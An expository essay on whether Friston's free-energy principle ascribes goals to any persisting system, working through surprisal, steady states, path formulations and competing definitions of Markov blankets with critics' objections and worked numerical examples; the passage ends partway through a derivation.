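# Whether the free-energy principle attributes goals to every persisting system

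## The free-energy principle and the question about goals

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced the free-energy principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. He and his co-workers have since extended it to any system that persists and has a statistical boundary separating it from its surroundings. They argue that every such system can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy, and thereby as avoiding states that are improbable for it. In everyday terms, the system acts to stay in its characteristic states, the ones it usually occupies.

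That sentence is clearly true of a person. Human body temperature stays near 37 degrees, and someone who is getting cold shivers, puts on a coat or goes indoors. It is also true of a bacterium, which keeps its chemistry within the range in which it can live by swimming towards food and pumping ions across its membrane. And it seems true of a stone, which stays solid, keeps its shape for centuries, and returns to the temperature of the ground after a hot afternoon. People don't ordinarily think a stone wants any of this. But if having a goal only means staying in characteristic states, the stone has goals. If having a goal means more than that, the sentence leaves out whatever distinguishes the person, and perhaps the bacterium, from the stone.

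In his lecture slides *Free energy and psychopathology*, Friston asks how a snowflake differs from a bird and answers that the bird "can act (to avoid surprises)". *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (2016) draws a similar distinction between living, which is revisiting characteristic states, and being, which is occupying them. But it places both under a single principle, and much of the dispute is about whether that principle can distinguish revisiting from occupying.

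### The basic terms

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a state's probability, −ln p. It is close to zero for states that a system is nearly always in, and it grows without limit as states get rarer. If a train runs on time nine mornings in ten, an on-time train has a surprisal of 0.1 and a late one 2.3. The same state can have different surprisal for different systems. Being under water, for example, has low surprisal for a trout and high surprisal for a cat. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that high surprisal does not mean that anyone consciously experiences surprise.

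A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and their observable effects. Someone who looks out at the pavement in the morning can see whether it is wet, but not whether it rained in the night. Suppose she believes that it rains on 30 per cent of nights, that rain leaves the pavement wet 90 per cent of the time, and that the pavement is also wet after 10 per cent of dry nights, perhaps because of street cleaners. Those three numbers fully specify a generative model of rain and wet pavement. Under this model, the pavement is wet on 34 per cent of mornings, so a wet pavement has a surprisal of 1.08. Once she has seen that the pavement is wet, the exact Bayesian probability that it rained is 79 per cent.

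Few real problems are that small. With many possible causes, adding up all the ways in which an observation could have come about takes too long, and then one cannot compute its surprisal directly. Variational free energy is the substitute. Take an observation *o*, hidden causes *s*, and any belief *q* about those causes, good or bad. Then

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}\left[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\,\right]$$

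In words, free energy is surprisal plus the divergence between the belief one holds and the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Free energy therefore never falls below surprisal, and whatever keeps free energy low keeps surprisal at least as low. The practical gain is that the right-hand side rearranges into an average, under *q*, of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*), which one can work out from the belief and the model without knowing the surprisal or the posterior. If the woman at the window shrugs and gives rain even odds, her divergence is 0.21 and her free energy 1.29. Moving to 79 per cent brings it down to 1.08, and no belief can bring it lower. (In spite of the name, no heat or work comes into it.)

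To get below 1.08 she would need a different observation, and to get one she has to act. The theory of active inference models both perception and action as minimizing free energy under a specified generative model. Someone who expects to be warm and feels a draught can conclude that it is a cold day, or she can shut the window. Shutting the window lowers her surprisal only because her model already gives a high probability to being warm. Preferences enter these models in the same way. Da Costa and colleagues describe how an agent's model treats "preferred" sensations as more likely, so that a preference is "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". A probability distribution over outcomes that is interpreted this way is called a prior preference. They also warn that "belief" here means a probability distribution, not what it means in ordinary talk about people.

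A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. In heredity, for example, the grandparents' genes help a geneticist predict a child's genes, but they add nothing once she knows both parents' genes. Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as an example of a blanket for the human body. A blanket divides the world into four groups of states. For a bacterium, the sugar in the water is an external state, the condition of its receptors is a sensory state, its inner chemistry is an internal state, and the turning of its flagella is an active state. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. Friston uses "particle" for any thing, meaning its internal states together with its blanket. Researchers disagree about exactly how to define a blanket and about which systems have one.

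Self-evidencing means acting to increase the evidence for the model one embodies. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), took the term from Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation. Hempel had noticed that the event being explained may be an indispensable part of the only evidence for the explanation. In Hohwy's example, a burglar would explain a footprint in the snow, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless until someone suggests that hoaxers made the print, because appealing to the burglar can't settle that doubt. Hohwy concludes that there is a boundary around the evidence, and that one can only infer what lies beyond it. The pattern can also involve action, as when a person who already suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for prints.

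Hohwy then applies the pattern to the brain. A brain that predicts its sensory input well, or acts so that the input comes to match its predictions, gathers evidence for its own model. If one regards the agent as that model, this is also evidence for the agent's existence. This adds nothing new mathematically, because surprisal is the negative logarithm of what statisticians call model evidence, so lowering one raises the other. Hohwy does not limit self-evidencing to clever creatures. In his later book, *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), he develops the notion a priori to describe any self-organizing thing that exists, and he infers that it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. Friston's formulations are broader than Hohwy's, which leaves some doubt about whether a stone counts, because a stone is not an obvious case of self-organization.

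### From the brain to every "thing"

Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, started from perception and from Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perceiving is a kind of inference. They proposed that a system can lower its free energy by changing how it samples the environment, which they identified with action, or by changing the probability distribution that its configuration encodes, which they identified with perception. Their argument for why a brain should do this was still informal. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A mathematical walkthrough and discussion of the free energy principle*, reconstruct it roughly as follows. Organisms resist a general tendency toward disorder, so they have to keep the entropy of their states low. Entropy is surprisal averaged over the long run. A brain cannot compute it but can compute free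 energy, so it minimizes free energy instead.

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) extended the principle to living things in general and gave it the structure it has kept since, with a Markov blanket and four groups of states. To show lifelike organization emerging from an arbitrary mixture, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of subsystems that influence only their near neighbours. He concluded that such organization is almost inevitable, and he already held that his criteria fit almost all real systems whose long-run averages settle down. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) dropped the restriction to life and attempted a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things.

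Up to that point, the mathematics mostly dealt with probabilities of states and needed a steady-state density, a probability distribution over a system's states that no longer changes with time. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) covers steady states first and then probabilities of paths, or whole trajectories. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022; journal publication 2023) uses paths throughout and does not assume that a steady state exists. This approach is appealing because a life from birth to old age is easier to describe as a typical path than as a condition to which someone keeps returning.

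The most important change in this history for the question about goals came in 2013, when Friston reversed the argument. He writes that the reasoning until then had been that systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist, because their sensory states would disperse without limit, and that biological systems must therefore minimize it. He thought this somewhat tautological and argued instead that any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy. Friston and colleagues later wrote that many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist, whereas the free-energy principle describes what things must do if they exist.

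On the older reasoning, minimizing free energy is a task that an organism can do badly, and if it does it badly enough, it dies. That looks a good deal like having a goal, since the organism has something to achieve and suffers if it fails. After the reversal, there is no such task, because anything with characteristic states and a boundary satisfies the description for as long as it has them. Friston and colleagues accept this. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which a physicist can use to derive the flight of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. They say that experiments cannot refute the principle, because it is mathematics, and can refute only the further claim that a specific generative model describes a specific creature. A definite goal, such as an animal's wanting sugar or warmth, therefore enters the theory only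 when somebody writes down a model.

The literature is careful to say that systems "appear" to infer, or behave "as if" they did. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a commentary on a 2025 book by the philosopher Kirchhoff, Friston explains that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. He compares it with treating the moon as a sphere, which involves no approximation for an astronomer tracking the moon's orbit. But an exact fit doesn't show whether the brain, or the stone, contains anything that could be called a "model" or a "belief". An as-if description fits what a system does without claiming that the system contains either.

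### Three senses of "goal"

The word "goal" covers at least three things, and a fair amount of the disagreement about the principle comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes "goal" just means a state that behaviour tends towards. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and tea cools to the temperature of the room. A thing has this kind of tendency if its dynamics carry it to that state, and an observer can identify the tendency from its behaviour. The marble also cannot make a mistake. If someone makes a dent halfway up the bowl and the marble comes to rest there, the dent is where it now tends to go.

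A target is something that the system represents and can miss. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and leaves a window open in January, the room may stay at 14. The dial still reads 20, and the room is six degrees below it whether or not anybody describes the thermostat as wanting anything. Philosophers can argue about whether a dial setting is a representation, but one can find out what the setting is without watching what the room usually does, and that is the feature that matters here. A system can have a tendency without a target, as the marble does, and a thermostat with a broken boiler has a target it has no tendency to reach.

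A system may also choose among plans for reaching an outcome. A traveller who has to be in Leeds by noon compares the 8.15 with the 9.05, and takes the coach if there is a strike. She needs a model of possible futures, most of which will never happen, and a way of ranking them. Active inference can model this kind of choice. In Da Costa and colleagues' models, an agent scores several courses of action by their expected free energy, which is expected cost minus expected information gain. The agent favours the course with the lowest score, and its prior preferences determine what counts as a cost.

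Everyone already knows that stones have goals in the sense of tendencies. It would be remarkable if the mathematics of the free-energy principle also implied that stones have targets, or outcomes they plan for.

### From persistence to preference

The argument that might deliver such a result has four stages: persistence, boundary, belief and preference. Friston and colleagues list most of its steps in *Path integrals*. They begin by supposing that something exists, in the sense of having characteristic states or dynamics, so persistence is a premise of the argument. Millidge and colleagues note that people who work with the principle are not usually concerned with whether a system has a steady state or how it got there. They take the steady state as an axiom and study how a system in that state must behave.

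*On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020) states that the existence of self-organizing systems implies a boundary between inside and outside. But lasting for a while is not obviously the same condition as having a Markov blanket. In 2013, Friston denied that a candle flame can have one, arguing that the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern of interactions in it almost at once. Yet a candle flame can burn all evening. So a stone that persists still needs a separate check for a Markov blanket.

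Friston and colleagues argue that for every path the blanket takes, there is a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. The internal path can be paired with this distribution and read as encoding a belief about what lies outside. In the 2013 version, Friston uses the joint probability density of the system and its surroundings as the generative model. This density gives how often each combination of states occurs, so the system doesn't need a separate component to do the modelling.

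A particle's typical sensory paths have low surprisal, and Friston and colleagues read surprisal as cost, so typical paths have low cost. They write that a system's most likely paths can be interpreted as its "preferred trajectories". Da Costa and colleagues similarly gloss the steady-state density, in a parenthesis, as the agent's preferences. Both treat what a system usually does as what it prefers. This reading is natural enough for an animal, because we have other grounds for thinking that animals want to be warm and fed. For a stone, the density describes it as lying in a field at about the temperature of the soil, and we have no other grounds for thinking that the stone wants this.

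Friston and colleagues, who derive the path version, are willing to include inert matter. They preface their derivation with J. B. S. Haldane's 1932 remark that if the scientific point of view is correct, we shall find life and mind, at least in rudimentary form, all through the universe. Yet they also divide particles into kinds. Inert particles have no active states, and Friston and colleagues ascribe apparent agency only to particles with a special arrangement of influences between active and internal states. They evidently do not want to treat a stone and a person alike. It is less clear whether the distinction follows from the principle or from conditions they add to it.

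## From lasting over time to avoiding surprising states

A stone and a person both last. To get from lasting to the avoidance of surprising states, Friston and colleagues begin with an equation that physicists use for anything that moves partly in a regular way and partly at random, such as a grain of pollen in water. It is the Langevin equation:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here *x* is the state of the system, which may be one number or many, and the dot stands for its rate of change. The flow *f*(*x*) is the rate at which *x* would change without random fluctuations. It depends only on the state, not on the time. The fluctuations ω are fast, and Friston and colleagues assume that they are Gaussian with covariance 2Γ, so Γ measures their strength.

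One can predict the probability that such a system will be in a given range of states, but not its exact course. If ten thousand copies of the system each start in a different state, the flow carries them along and the fluctuations spread them out. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how their distribution changes. In some systems the two effects eventually balance. The copies still move, but as many enter any region of states as leave it, so the distribution stops changing and is called a steady-state density.

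Friston and colleagues connect this to lasting by definition, writing that if a thing exists over some timescale, its density does not change over that timescale. The density comes with an attractor, a set of states that the system ends up in wherever it starts, and these are its characteristic states. A system can have many such states. A gas that has spread evenly through a room is in a steady state, although each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics covers steady states of both high and low entropy. They add the requirement of low entropy later, for the self-organization of living things.

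### How the flow splits

Once there is a steady-state density *p*(*x*), there is also a surprisal, ℑ(*x*) = −ln *p*(*x*), with a density in place of a probability if *x* is continuous. One can then rewrite the flow in terms of it:

$$f(x) = -\Gamma\nabla\Im(x) + Q\nabla\Im(x) - \Lambda(x)$$

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply, so the term with −Γ moves the system towards states of lower surprisal. *Q* is an antisymmetric matrix, so multiplying the gradient by it gives a direction at right angles to the gradient. This part, the solenoidal flow, moves the system between states of equal surprisal. Λ corrects for variation in *Q* from state to state, and is zero if *Q* is constant.

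The flow must have a downhill part because fluctuations alone would spread the copies ever more thinly. The density stays constant only if the flow returns copies to the crowded region as fast as the fluctuations drive them out. With a single variable, this balance is *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*) = Γ d*p*/d*x*. Dividing both sides by *p* gives *f* = Γ d(ln *p*)/d*x*, which is −Γ dℑ/d*x*.

So any system with a steady state of this kind has a flow that descends surprisal, apart from any part of the flow that circulates. But the flow and the fluctuations produce the density, and we compute surprisal from that density, so surprisal does not cause the motion. Saying that the system moves towards states of low surprisal just describes where its flow takes it.

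In her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), the philosopher Kathryn Nave illustrates the circulating part with the daily rhythm of body temperature, which cycles through equally viable values as well as returning to a set point. Millidge and colleagues explain that circulation leaves the entropy of the density unchanged but gives the process a direction in time. A steady state with circulation is a non-equilibrium steady state. Organisms need a constant supply of energy to stay in such a state, and so do convection cells in a heated layer of liquid.

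Friston suggested in 2013 that circulation might be the key to characterizing life, since a petrified stone also has low entropy but does not move around among its states. Nave answers that nonliving things circulate too, such as planets in their orbits and water between sea and sky. She adds that minimizing surprisal requires only the downhill part of the flow, so circulation is compatible with the free-energy principle but not required by it.

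### A stone and an animal at 37 degrees

The following example is invented for this report. Here *x* is a thing's temperature in degrees Celsius, and time is in hours. The flow is −2(*x* − 37) and the fluctuation strength Γ is 0.5. At 38 degrees the flow cools the thing at 2 degrees an hour, at 36 degrees it warms the thing at the same rate, and at 37 degrees the flow is zero.

The steady-state density is Gaussian with mean 37 and variance 0.25. Its standard deviation is half a degree, so the temperature is between 36 and 38 about 95 per cent of the time. The surprisal is 2(*x* − 37)² plus a constant, and its gradient is 4(*x* − 37). Multiplying the gradient by −Γ, which is −0.5, gives the flow we started with. The flow has no circulating part because there is only one variable.

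At 38 degrees the surprisal is 2 nats higher than at 37 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), and the density is about a seventh of its peak. At 39 degrees the surprisal is 8 nats higher than at 37, and the density is about a three-thousandth of its peak.

This is a passable model of a warm-blooded animal. It is an equally good model of a stone in a room heated to 37 degrees, if draughts and people walking past make the stone's temperature fluctuate. The animal has to sweat or pant to lose the heat its body makes, while the stone does nothing. But someone who had only the two temperature records could not tell which was which, however long the records were.

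Then the heating fails and the room cools to 20 degrees. The stone's flow becomes −2(*x* − 20), and within a few hours its characteristic temperature is 20. For the stone, 20 degrees had a surprisal 578 nats above that of 37 degrees in the warm room, and in the cold room 37 has a surprisal 578 nats above that of 20. The animal, however, burns more fuel, fluffs up its fur and stays close to 37. The statistics from the warm room could not have revealed this difference, because it appears only at other room temperatures.

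A defender can correctly reply that the density covers a system together with its surroundings, so the room's temperature is one of the variables. If that temperature varies between 10 and 37 degrees over the year, the joint density will show the stone's temperature rising and falling with the room's while the animal's barely changes, which is why tests that vary the environment are informative. But the stone in its room still has a steady state, and the flow still descends surprisal. The stone and the animal differ in the shape of their densities, but whatever follows merely from having a steady-state density is true of both, and so far that is only a tendency.

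### Organisms that change

In the temperature example, the problem appears to be that too many things have steady states. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which works towards a general theory of agency, lists pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms as things that may all be described in this way. Nave traces this breadth to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who equated survival with stability in the 1950s. For Ashby, an organism survives as long as certain essential variables stay within limits. He accepted the consequence that a pendulum coming to rest differs from an animal only in how complicated the mechanism is.

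Nave's main objection, though, is that the description does not fit organisms. It fits the pendulum very well.

Nave begins with the routines in people's behaviour, citing a study that could predict from mobile phone records where people would be over three months, with 93 per cent accuracy. But at the end of those three months, someone may move to another country permanently and still be alive. Nave argues that if surviving meant keeping to one probability distribution, changing home or career would count as dying.

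One could instead apply the principle only to essential variables such as temperature and blood oxygen. Nave thinks neither Ashby nor Friston has an account of which variables are essential. Bodies also change a good deal. An embryo turns from a bundle of similar cells into a newborn. About 500 species of fish can change sex. When enough short-horned grasshoppers crowd together, they turn into swarming locusts, which have different bodies and behaviour. Even the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally lives on glucose, starts making enzymes to digest lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, so digesting lactose goes from having zero probability to being usual.

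The mathematics can accommodate more of this than one might expect. Suppose a patient gets a fever and her set point rises from 37 to 39 degrees. The fever violates the steady state if the equation treats 37 as a constant. But if the set point is a variable, her temperatures over thirty years may well have a steady density, with a small second peak near 39. Some defenders apply the same reasoning on a much larger scale and look for the steady density in the species. A single bacterium may switch to lactose once in its life, but in a large enough population the share living on lactose could stay constant.

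Nave objects that if we may change the scale at will, we can keep changing it until the density is steady, and then the principle predicts nothing. Nave also objects that the density of a whole species may not usefully describe any member, because every member, including a human, dies with most of the possibilities untried. To show how large a set of possibilities can be, Nave quotes an estimate by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids once would take 10³⁹ times the present age of the universe.

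Her deeper complaint is that an organism has no fixed list of possible states for a probability density to cover. A pendulum does have one, because every combination of angle and speed can be written down beforehand, and the equations still predict what will happen if somebody lengthens the string. A powerful laser could vaporize the pendulum, but then there would be no pendulum left to describe. An organism, however, can survive an outside change that adds new states to its list.

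*E. coli* may have acquired one of its genes for digesting lactose in this way, from another organism. Before that, Nave argues, digesting lactose was not among its possible states on any timescale. Her other example is her great-grandmother, who was born before aeroplanes existed and lived until people routinely crossed the Atlantic in them. Over those ninety years, neither she nor humanity settled into a stable distribution. Nave's 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, continues the criticism by arguing against the idea that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive.

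Nave's argument does not depend on chance. She allows that an all-knowing demon could predict what would become of the bacterium, but only by following its whole environment as well. The new gene's effect depends on which genes the cell already has, and whether it helps the cell colonize guts depends on whether there are mammals. I think this objection proves less than Nave wants, because the free-energy principle also describes a system together with its environment. A sufficiently detailed description of the bacterium and its surroundings would include the molecules of the gene before the bacterium acquired it. But that description would not guarantee that the whole ever reaches a steady state, which seems doubtful for a world that keeps producing new genes and machines. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, likewise connect the open-ended evolution of living systems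 with reorganization that nobody could have specified in advance.

### Organisms that remember

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, object to the steady state because organisms have histories. As enactivists, they regard mind as something that self-maintaining living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings. When a system settles into a steady state, its starting point eventually stops affecting it. In the temperature example, an animal that starts at 41 degrees is, after three hours, on average only a hundredth of a degree warmer than one that started at 37. But an organism's acquired immunity, habits, injuries and skills all depend on what happened to it earlier, and often on the order in which it happened.

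Di Paolo and colleagues also argue that an organism that adapts cannot be in a steady state. An organism heading for trouble has to change the tendency taking it there. It does this by altering parameters, constraints or its coupling to the environment, which changes the flow. In a steady state the density does not change, and they argue that this requires an unchanging flow.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a parameter. Shivering changes the rate at which a body produces heat, but if a model includes that rate as a variable, the modelled system can stay in its steady state while the animal shivers. Learning to drive is harder to model this way. Di Paolo and colleagues consider the suggestion that a whole life is one large steady state in which a person switches between smaller regimes. They object that this would make all of the person's activities statistically routine,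 including learning to drive for the first time, which is not routine for anyone.

They conclude only that the principle, as it stood when they wrote, is incompatible with enactivism. They do not object to using it as a research tool where its assumptions hold, and they add that a version without the steady state might change the situation.

### Steady for long enough

One reply is already in Friston and colleagues' definition, which only requires the density to stay the same over a particular timescale. A candle burns steadily for ten minutes even if it will be gone by midnight. A woman's temperature has a steady density this month although she was once an embryo. On this view, a grasshopper has one steady state and a locust another, and the principle applies to each.

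Modellers routinely make approximations like this, and there is nothing wrong with that. But this one doesn't cover the change from grasshopper to locust. Di Paolo and colleagues ask what triggers such transitions, how long they last and what regulates them, given that nothing guarantees that free energy is minimized during them. The principle doesn't specify when its assumption holds, so that information has to come from biology.

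A system's characteristic states also depend on the timescale chosen. Over a week in July, a caterpillar's characteristic states are being on a leaf and eating, but over a year they also include hanging in a chrysalis and flying. If characteristic states were goals, whether the animal had the goal of remaining a caterpillar would depend on which timescale we chose.

Perhaps an organism only has to find some steady state, and may leave the one it is in. Nave thinks this requirement is too easy to satisfy. Some bacteria respond to a shortage of food by turning into spores that can last for thousands of years. Alaskan wood frogs can spend up to seven months frozen solid. A few Buddhist monks in Japan have mummified themselves. These conditions are all very stable, so the requirement gives no reason to rate a feeding bacterium as better off than a spore, or a living monk as better off than a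 mummy, even though becoming a mummy is not self-preservation in the ordinary sense.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, want to keep both enactivism and the free-energy principle. They appeal to metastable systems, which on average revisit their attracting states but never settle in any of them. In such a system, large-scale patterns of coordination keep forming and dissolving, and they argue that this allows learning that depends on the system's history. They expect that systems that choose actions by expected free energy will tend to be metastable, though they concede that, as far as they know, nobody has built the formal models. Such models would also have to show more than movement among a fixed set of patterns, since Nave's objection is about patterns that were never in the set.

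### Typical paths

The more radical reply is the path formulation, which gives up the steady state. Physicists call the surprisal of a path, given where it starts, its action. For a single variable, and leaving out a constant and a term that Friston and colleagues also omit for simplicity, it is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{4\Gamma}\int \left(\dot{x} - f(x)\right)^2 dt$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between how the system moves and how the flow alone would move it. The most likely path is the one on which this difference is always zero. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes this path as the least surprising one a system can take.

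Suppose that a boat is drifting down a long, straight river at 3 kilometres an hour, while eddies push it back and forth with Γ = 0.5. The boat has no steady state, because its probable position moves downstream and becomes less certain with every hour. But it still has a most likely path, which is to drift downstream at 3 kilometres an hour. For the boat to stay in one place for an hour, the eddies would have to cancel the current the whole time, and the surprisal of that path is 4.5 nats higher than that of the most likely path.

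This goes a long way towards meeting the objection from history. A path is a history, and where it starts makes a difference to how it goes on. It does less for Nave's complaint about the list of states, because nobody can work out a path without first writing down the variables and the flow, and she denies that anyone can do this in advance for an organism. (She has no objection to doing it afterwards, for the course that a life in fact took.)

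The path formulation also changes what "characteristic" means. In a steady state, the characteristic states are the ones a system returns to after a disturbance. On the path formulation, a system's characteristic behaviour is the path it would follow from its current state if nothing random interfered, and it need not return to anything. If an eddy pushes the boat fifty metres downstream, nothing returns it to its old course, and its most likely path now starts fifty metres further down.

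This hardly matters for the boat, but it does for an animal that falls through the ice. If the animal's characteristic states are those of a steady state near 37 degrees, freezing takes it into states of very high surprisal, and it is at least understandable that somebody would say the animal is trying to avoid them. On the path formulation, however, once the animal is too cold to shiver or climb out, its most likely path is to keep cooling until it reaches the temperature of the water. A path on which it recovered would have higher surprisal.

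## Definitions of a Markov blanket and the systems that satisfy them

Whether a persisting system has a Markov blanket depends on the definition of a Markov blanket. Papers on the free-energy principle have used three definitions, and an older one comes from the study of probabilistic networks.

### Four definitions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the older definition in the 1980s. In his networks, an arrow from one variable (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child's probability depends on the parent. The arrows may never lead back to where they started. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its parents pa(*x*ᵢ):

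$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big)$$

As Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, a blanket *B* for a variable *x* in such a network consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For someone who knows *B*, the rest of the network adds nothing:

$$p(x \mid \text{all other variables}) = p(x \mid B)$$

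The wet pavement example shows why the children's other parents belong in the blanket. Rain and street cleaners both wet the pavement, and neither affects the other. But if the woman at the window has seen the wet pavement and then learns that the cleaners came, and that they would have wetted it in any weather, the probability that it rained falls from 79 per cent back to 30. The blanket for rain therefore has to contain the cleaners as well as the pavement.

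An organism and its surroundings do not form a network of this kind, because they influence each other in a loop. The sugar around a bacterium changes how it swims, and its swimming changes how much sugar is around it. Drawing a separate node for each variable at each moment removes the loop. But Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) point out in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that this gives a different sort of blanket, in which the present state of the whole system separates its past from its future. They warn that one cannot read parents and children directly from the flow.

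Several papers therefore define the blanket by the steady-state density. Let η stand for the external states, μ for the internal states and *b* for the blanket states, all at the same moment. The steady-state blanket exists if

$$p(\eta,\mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\,p(\mu \mid b)$$

If a system has a Markov blanket, someone who knows the present state of the boundary learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. If the density is Gaussian, one can test for this by inverting the covariance matrix and checking whether the entry *H*ημ of the resulting matrix *H* is zero.

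Another definition is about the flow, and so about which variables influence which. It requires that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other's rate of change:

$$\frac{\partial f_\mu}{\partial \eta}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial f_\eta}{\partial \mu}=0$$

*Life as we know it* gives a stricter definition with four groups of states. The flow of external and sensory states may depend on anything except internal states, and the flow of active and internal states may depend on anything except external states. So no variable, even in the boundary, has a flow that depends on both internal and external states.

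The most recent definition has the same form as the steady-state one, with whole paths over a period from 0 to *T* in place of momentary states:

$$p\big(\eta_{[0,T]},\mu_{[0,T]} \mid b_{[0,T]}\big)=p\big(\eta_{[0,T]} \mid b_{[0,T]}\big)\,p\big(\mu_{[0,T]} \mid b_{[0,T]}\big)$$

Given the complete record of the boundary, the record of the outside adds no information about the record of the inside. Friston and colleagues derive this path blanket from the strict coupling pattern and the assumption that the fluctuations of the different groups are independent.

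### Why the definitions come apart

For some years researchers treated these conditions as more or less the same. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that the 2013 paper defines the blanket by the coupling pattern, whereas later papers define it by the steady-state density. They proved that neither condition implies the other, contrary to Friston's claim in his 2019 monograph that the coupling pattern implies the steady-state blanket.

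Their proof consists of two counterexamples, both linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In one, all the couplings that the strict pattern permits have strength −2/3, and the outside and the inside don't directly influence each other. Yet the entry of the inverse covariance that would have to be zero for a steady-state blanket is −12/85, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.15 between outside and inside when the boundary is known. In the other, the inside and the outside directly influence each other with a strength of about −0.08. Biehl and his co-authors found this value by solving a fifth-degree equation. It makes the dependencies cancel, so the steady-state blanket still exists.

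Two smaller systems, invented here as illustrations, show why this happens. Each has one outside variable η, one boundary variable *b* and one inside variable μ, and each variable has independent noise with Γ = 1.

System A is three rooms in a row. The variables are the rooms' temperatures, as differences from the temperature outdoors. Neighbouring rooms exchange heat through the wall between them, and the two end rooms also lose heat to the outdoors:

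$$f_\eta=-2\eta+b,\qquad f_b=\eta-2b+\mu,\qquad f_\mu=b-2\mu$$

System B is three pools down a stream. Water runs from the upper pool to the middle one and from there to the lower one, and each pool's temperature moves towards that of the pool above it. Nothing flows back up:

$$f_\eta=-\eta,\qquad f_b=\eta-b,\qquad f_\mu=b-\mu$$

In both systems η and μ have no direct influence on each other. To test for a steady-state blanket, one takes the covariance of η and μ and subtracts the part that *b* accounts for:

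$$\mathrm{cov}(\eta,\mu \mid b)=\mathrm{cov}(\eta,\mu)-\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\eta,b)\,\mathrm{cov}(b,\mu)}{\mathrm{var}(b)}$$

For the rooms, this is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2)/1, which is zero. One can see the same thing in the inverse covariance. Because each coupling is equally strong in both directions, *H* is just the table of coefficients in the flow with the signs reversed:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

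The zeros in the corners mean that the rooms have a steady-state blanket.

For the pools, the calculation is 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2), which is −1/24. So the pools have no steady-state blanket, although warmth can reach the lower pool only through the middle one. Suppose the middle pool is at its usual temperature and the upper pool is unusually warm. Then the middle pool has probably been warming up, and was a little cooler a while ago. The lower pool contains water that left the middle pool a while ago, so it is probably a little cool. The upper pool's temperature therefore provides information about the middle pool's recent temperature that the middle pool's present temperature does not.

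A full record of the middle pool would reveal it. Given that record and the starting temperatures of all three pools, an observer learns nothing more about the lower pool from the record of the upper one. So the pools have a path blanket.

The rooms do not satisfy this definition, because the middle room's temperature responds to both of its neighbours, much as the pavement responds to both rain and street cleaners. If the record shows the middle room warming quickly and the left-hand room was cold at the time, the right-hand room was probably warm. In the formula for the surprisal of a path, the term for the middle room is the square of *ḃ* − η + 2*b* − μ. Multiplying it out produces a product of η and μ, whereas no term for the pools contains both variables.

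| Condition | Rooms (System A) | Pools (System B) |
|---|---|---|
| No direct coupling between inside and outside | holds | holds |
| No flow depends on both inside and outside | fails | holds |
| Steady-state blanket | holds | fails |
| Path blanket | fails | holds |

Two effects relate the temperatures of the middle room's neighbours at any single moment. The middle room warms both neighbours, which makes their temperatures alike, and it also responds to both, which makes their temperatures differ once its own is known. These effects cancel exactly when the couplings are equal in both directions. If the middle room's influence on the right-hand one were a tenth stronger, with nothing else changed, the covariance of the neighbours' temperatures given *b* would be 0.003 instead of zero.

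### How rare steady-state blankets are

To find out how often such a cancellation happens, Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems, whose flow is a matrix of couplings *J* times the distance of each variable from its average. These systems settle into a Gaussian steady state, so one can calculate *H* instead of estimating it from simulations. The team also chose linear systems because they are the simplest that can have a loop of perception and action and stay out of equilibrium. They argue that if the independence fails here, it is unlikely to hold in nonlinear systems, whose parts interact in more complicated ways.

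They write *J* as −*I* + *C*. Left to itself, each variable returns to its average at rate 1, and *C* contains the couplings between variables, which they assume are weak. They impose the strict coupling pattern and expand *H* in powers of *C*. To first order, *H*ημ is zero and the blanket exists. To second order, with one variable of each kind and noise of strength ς², it is

$$H_{\eta\mu}=-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^{2}}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}+C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}\right)$$

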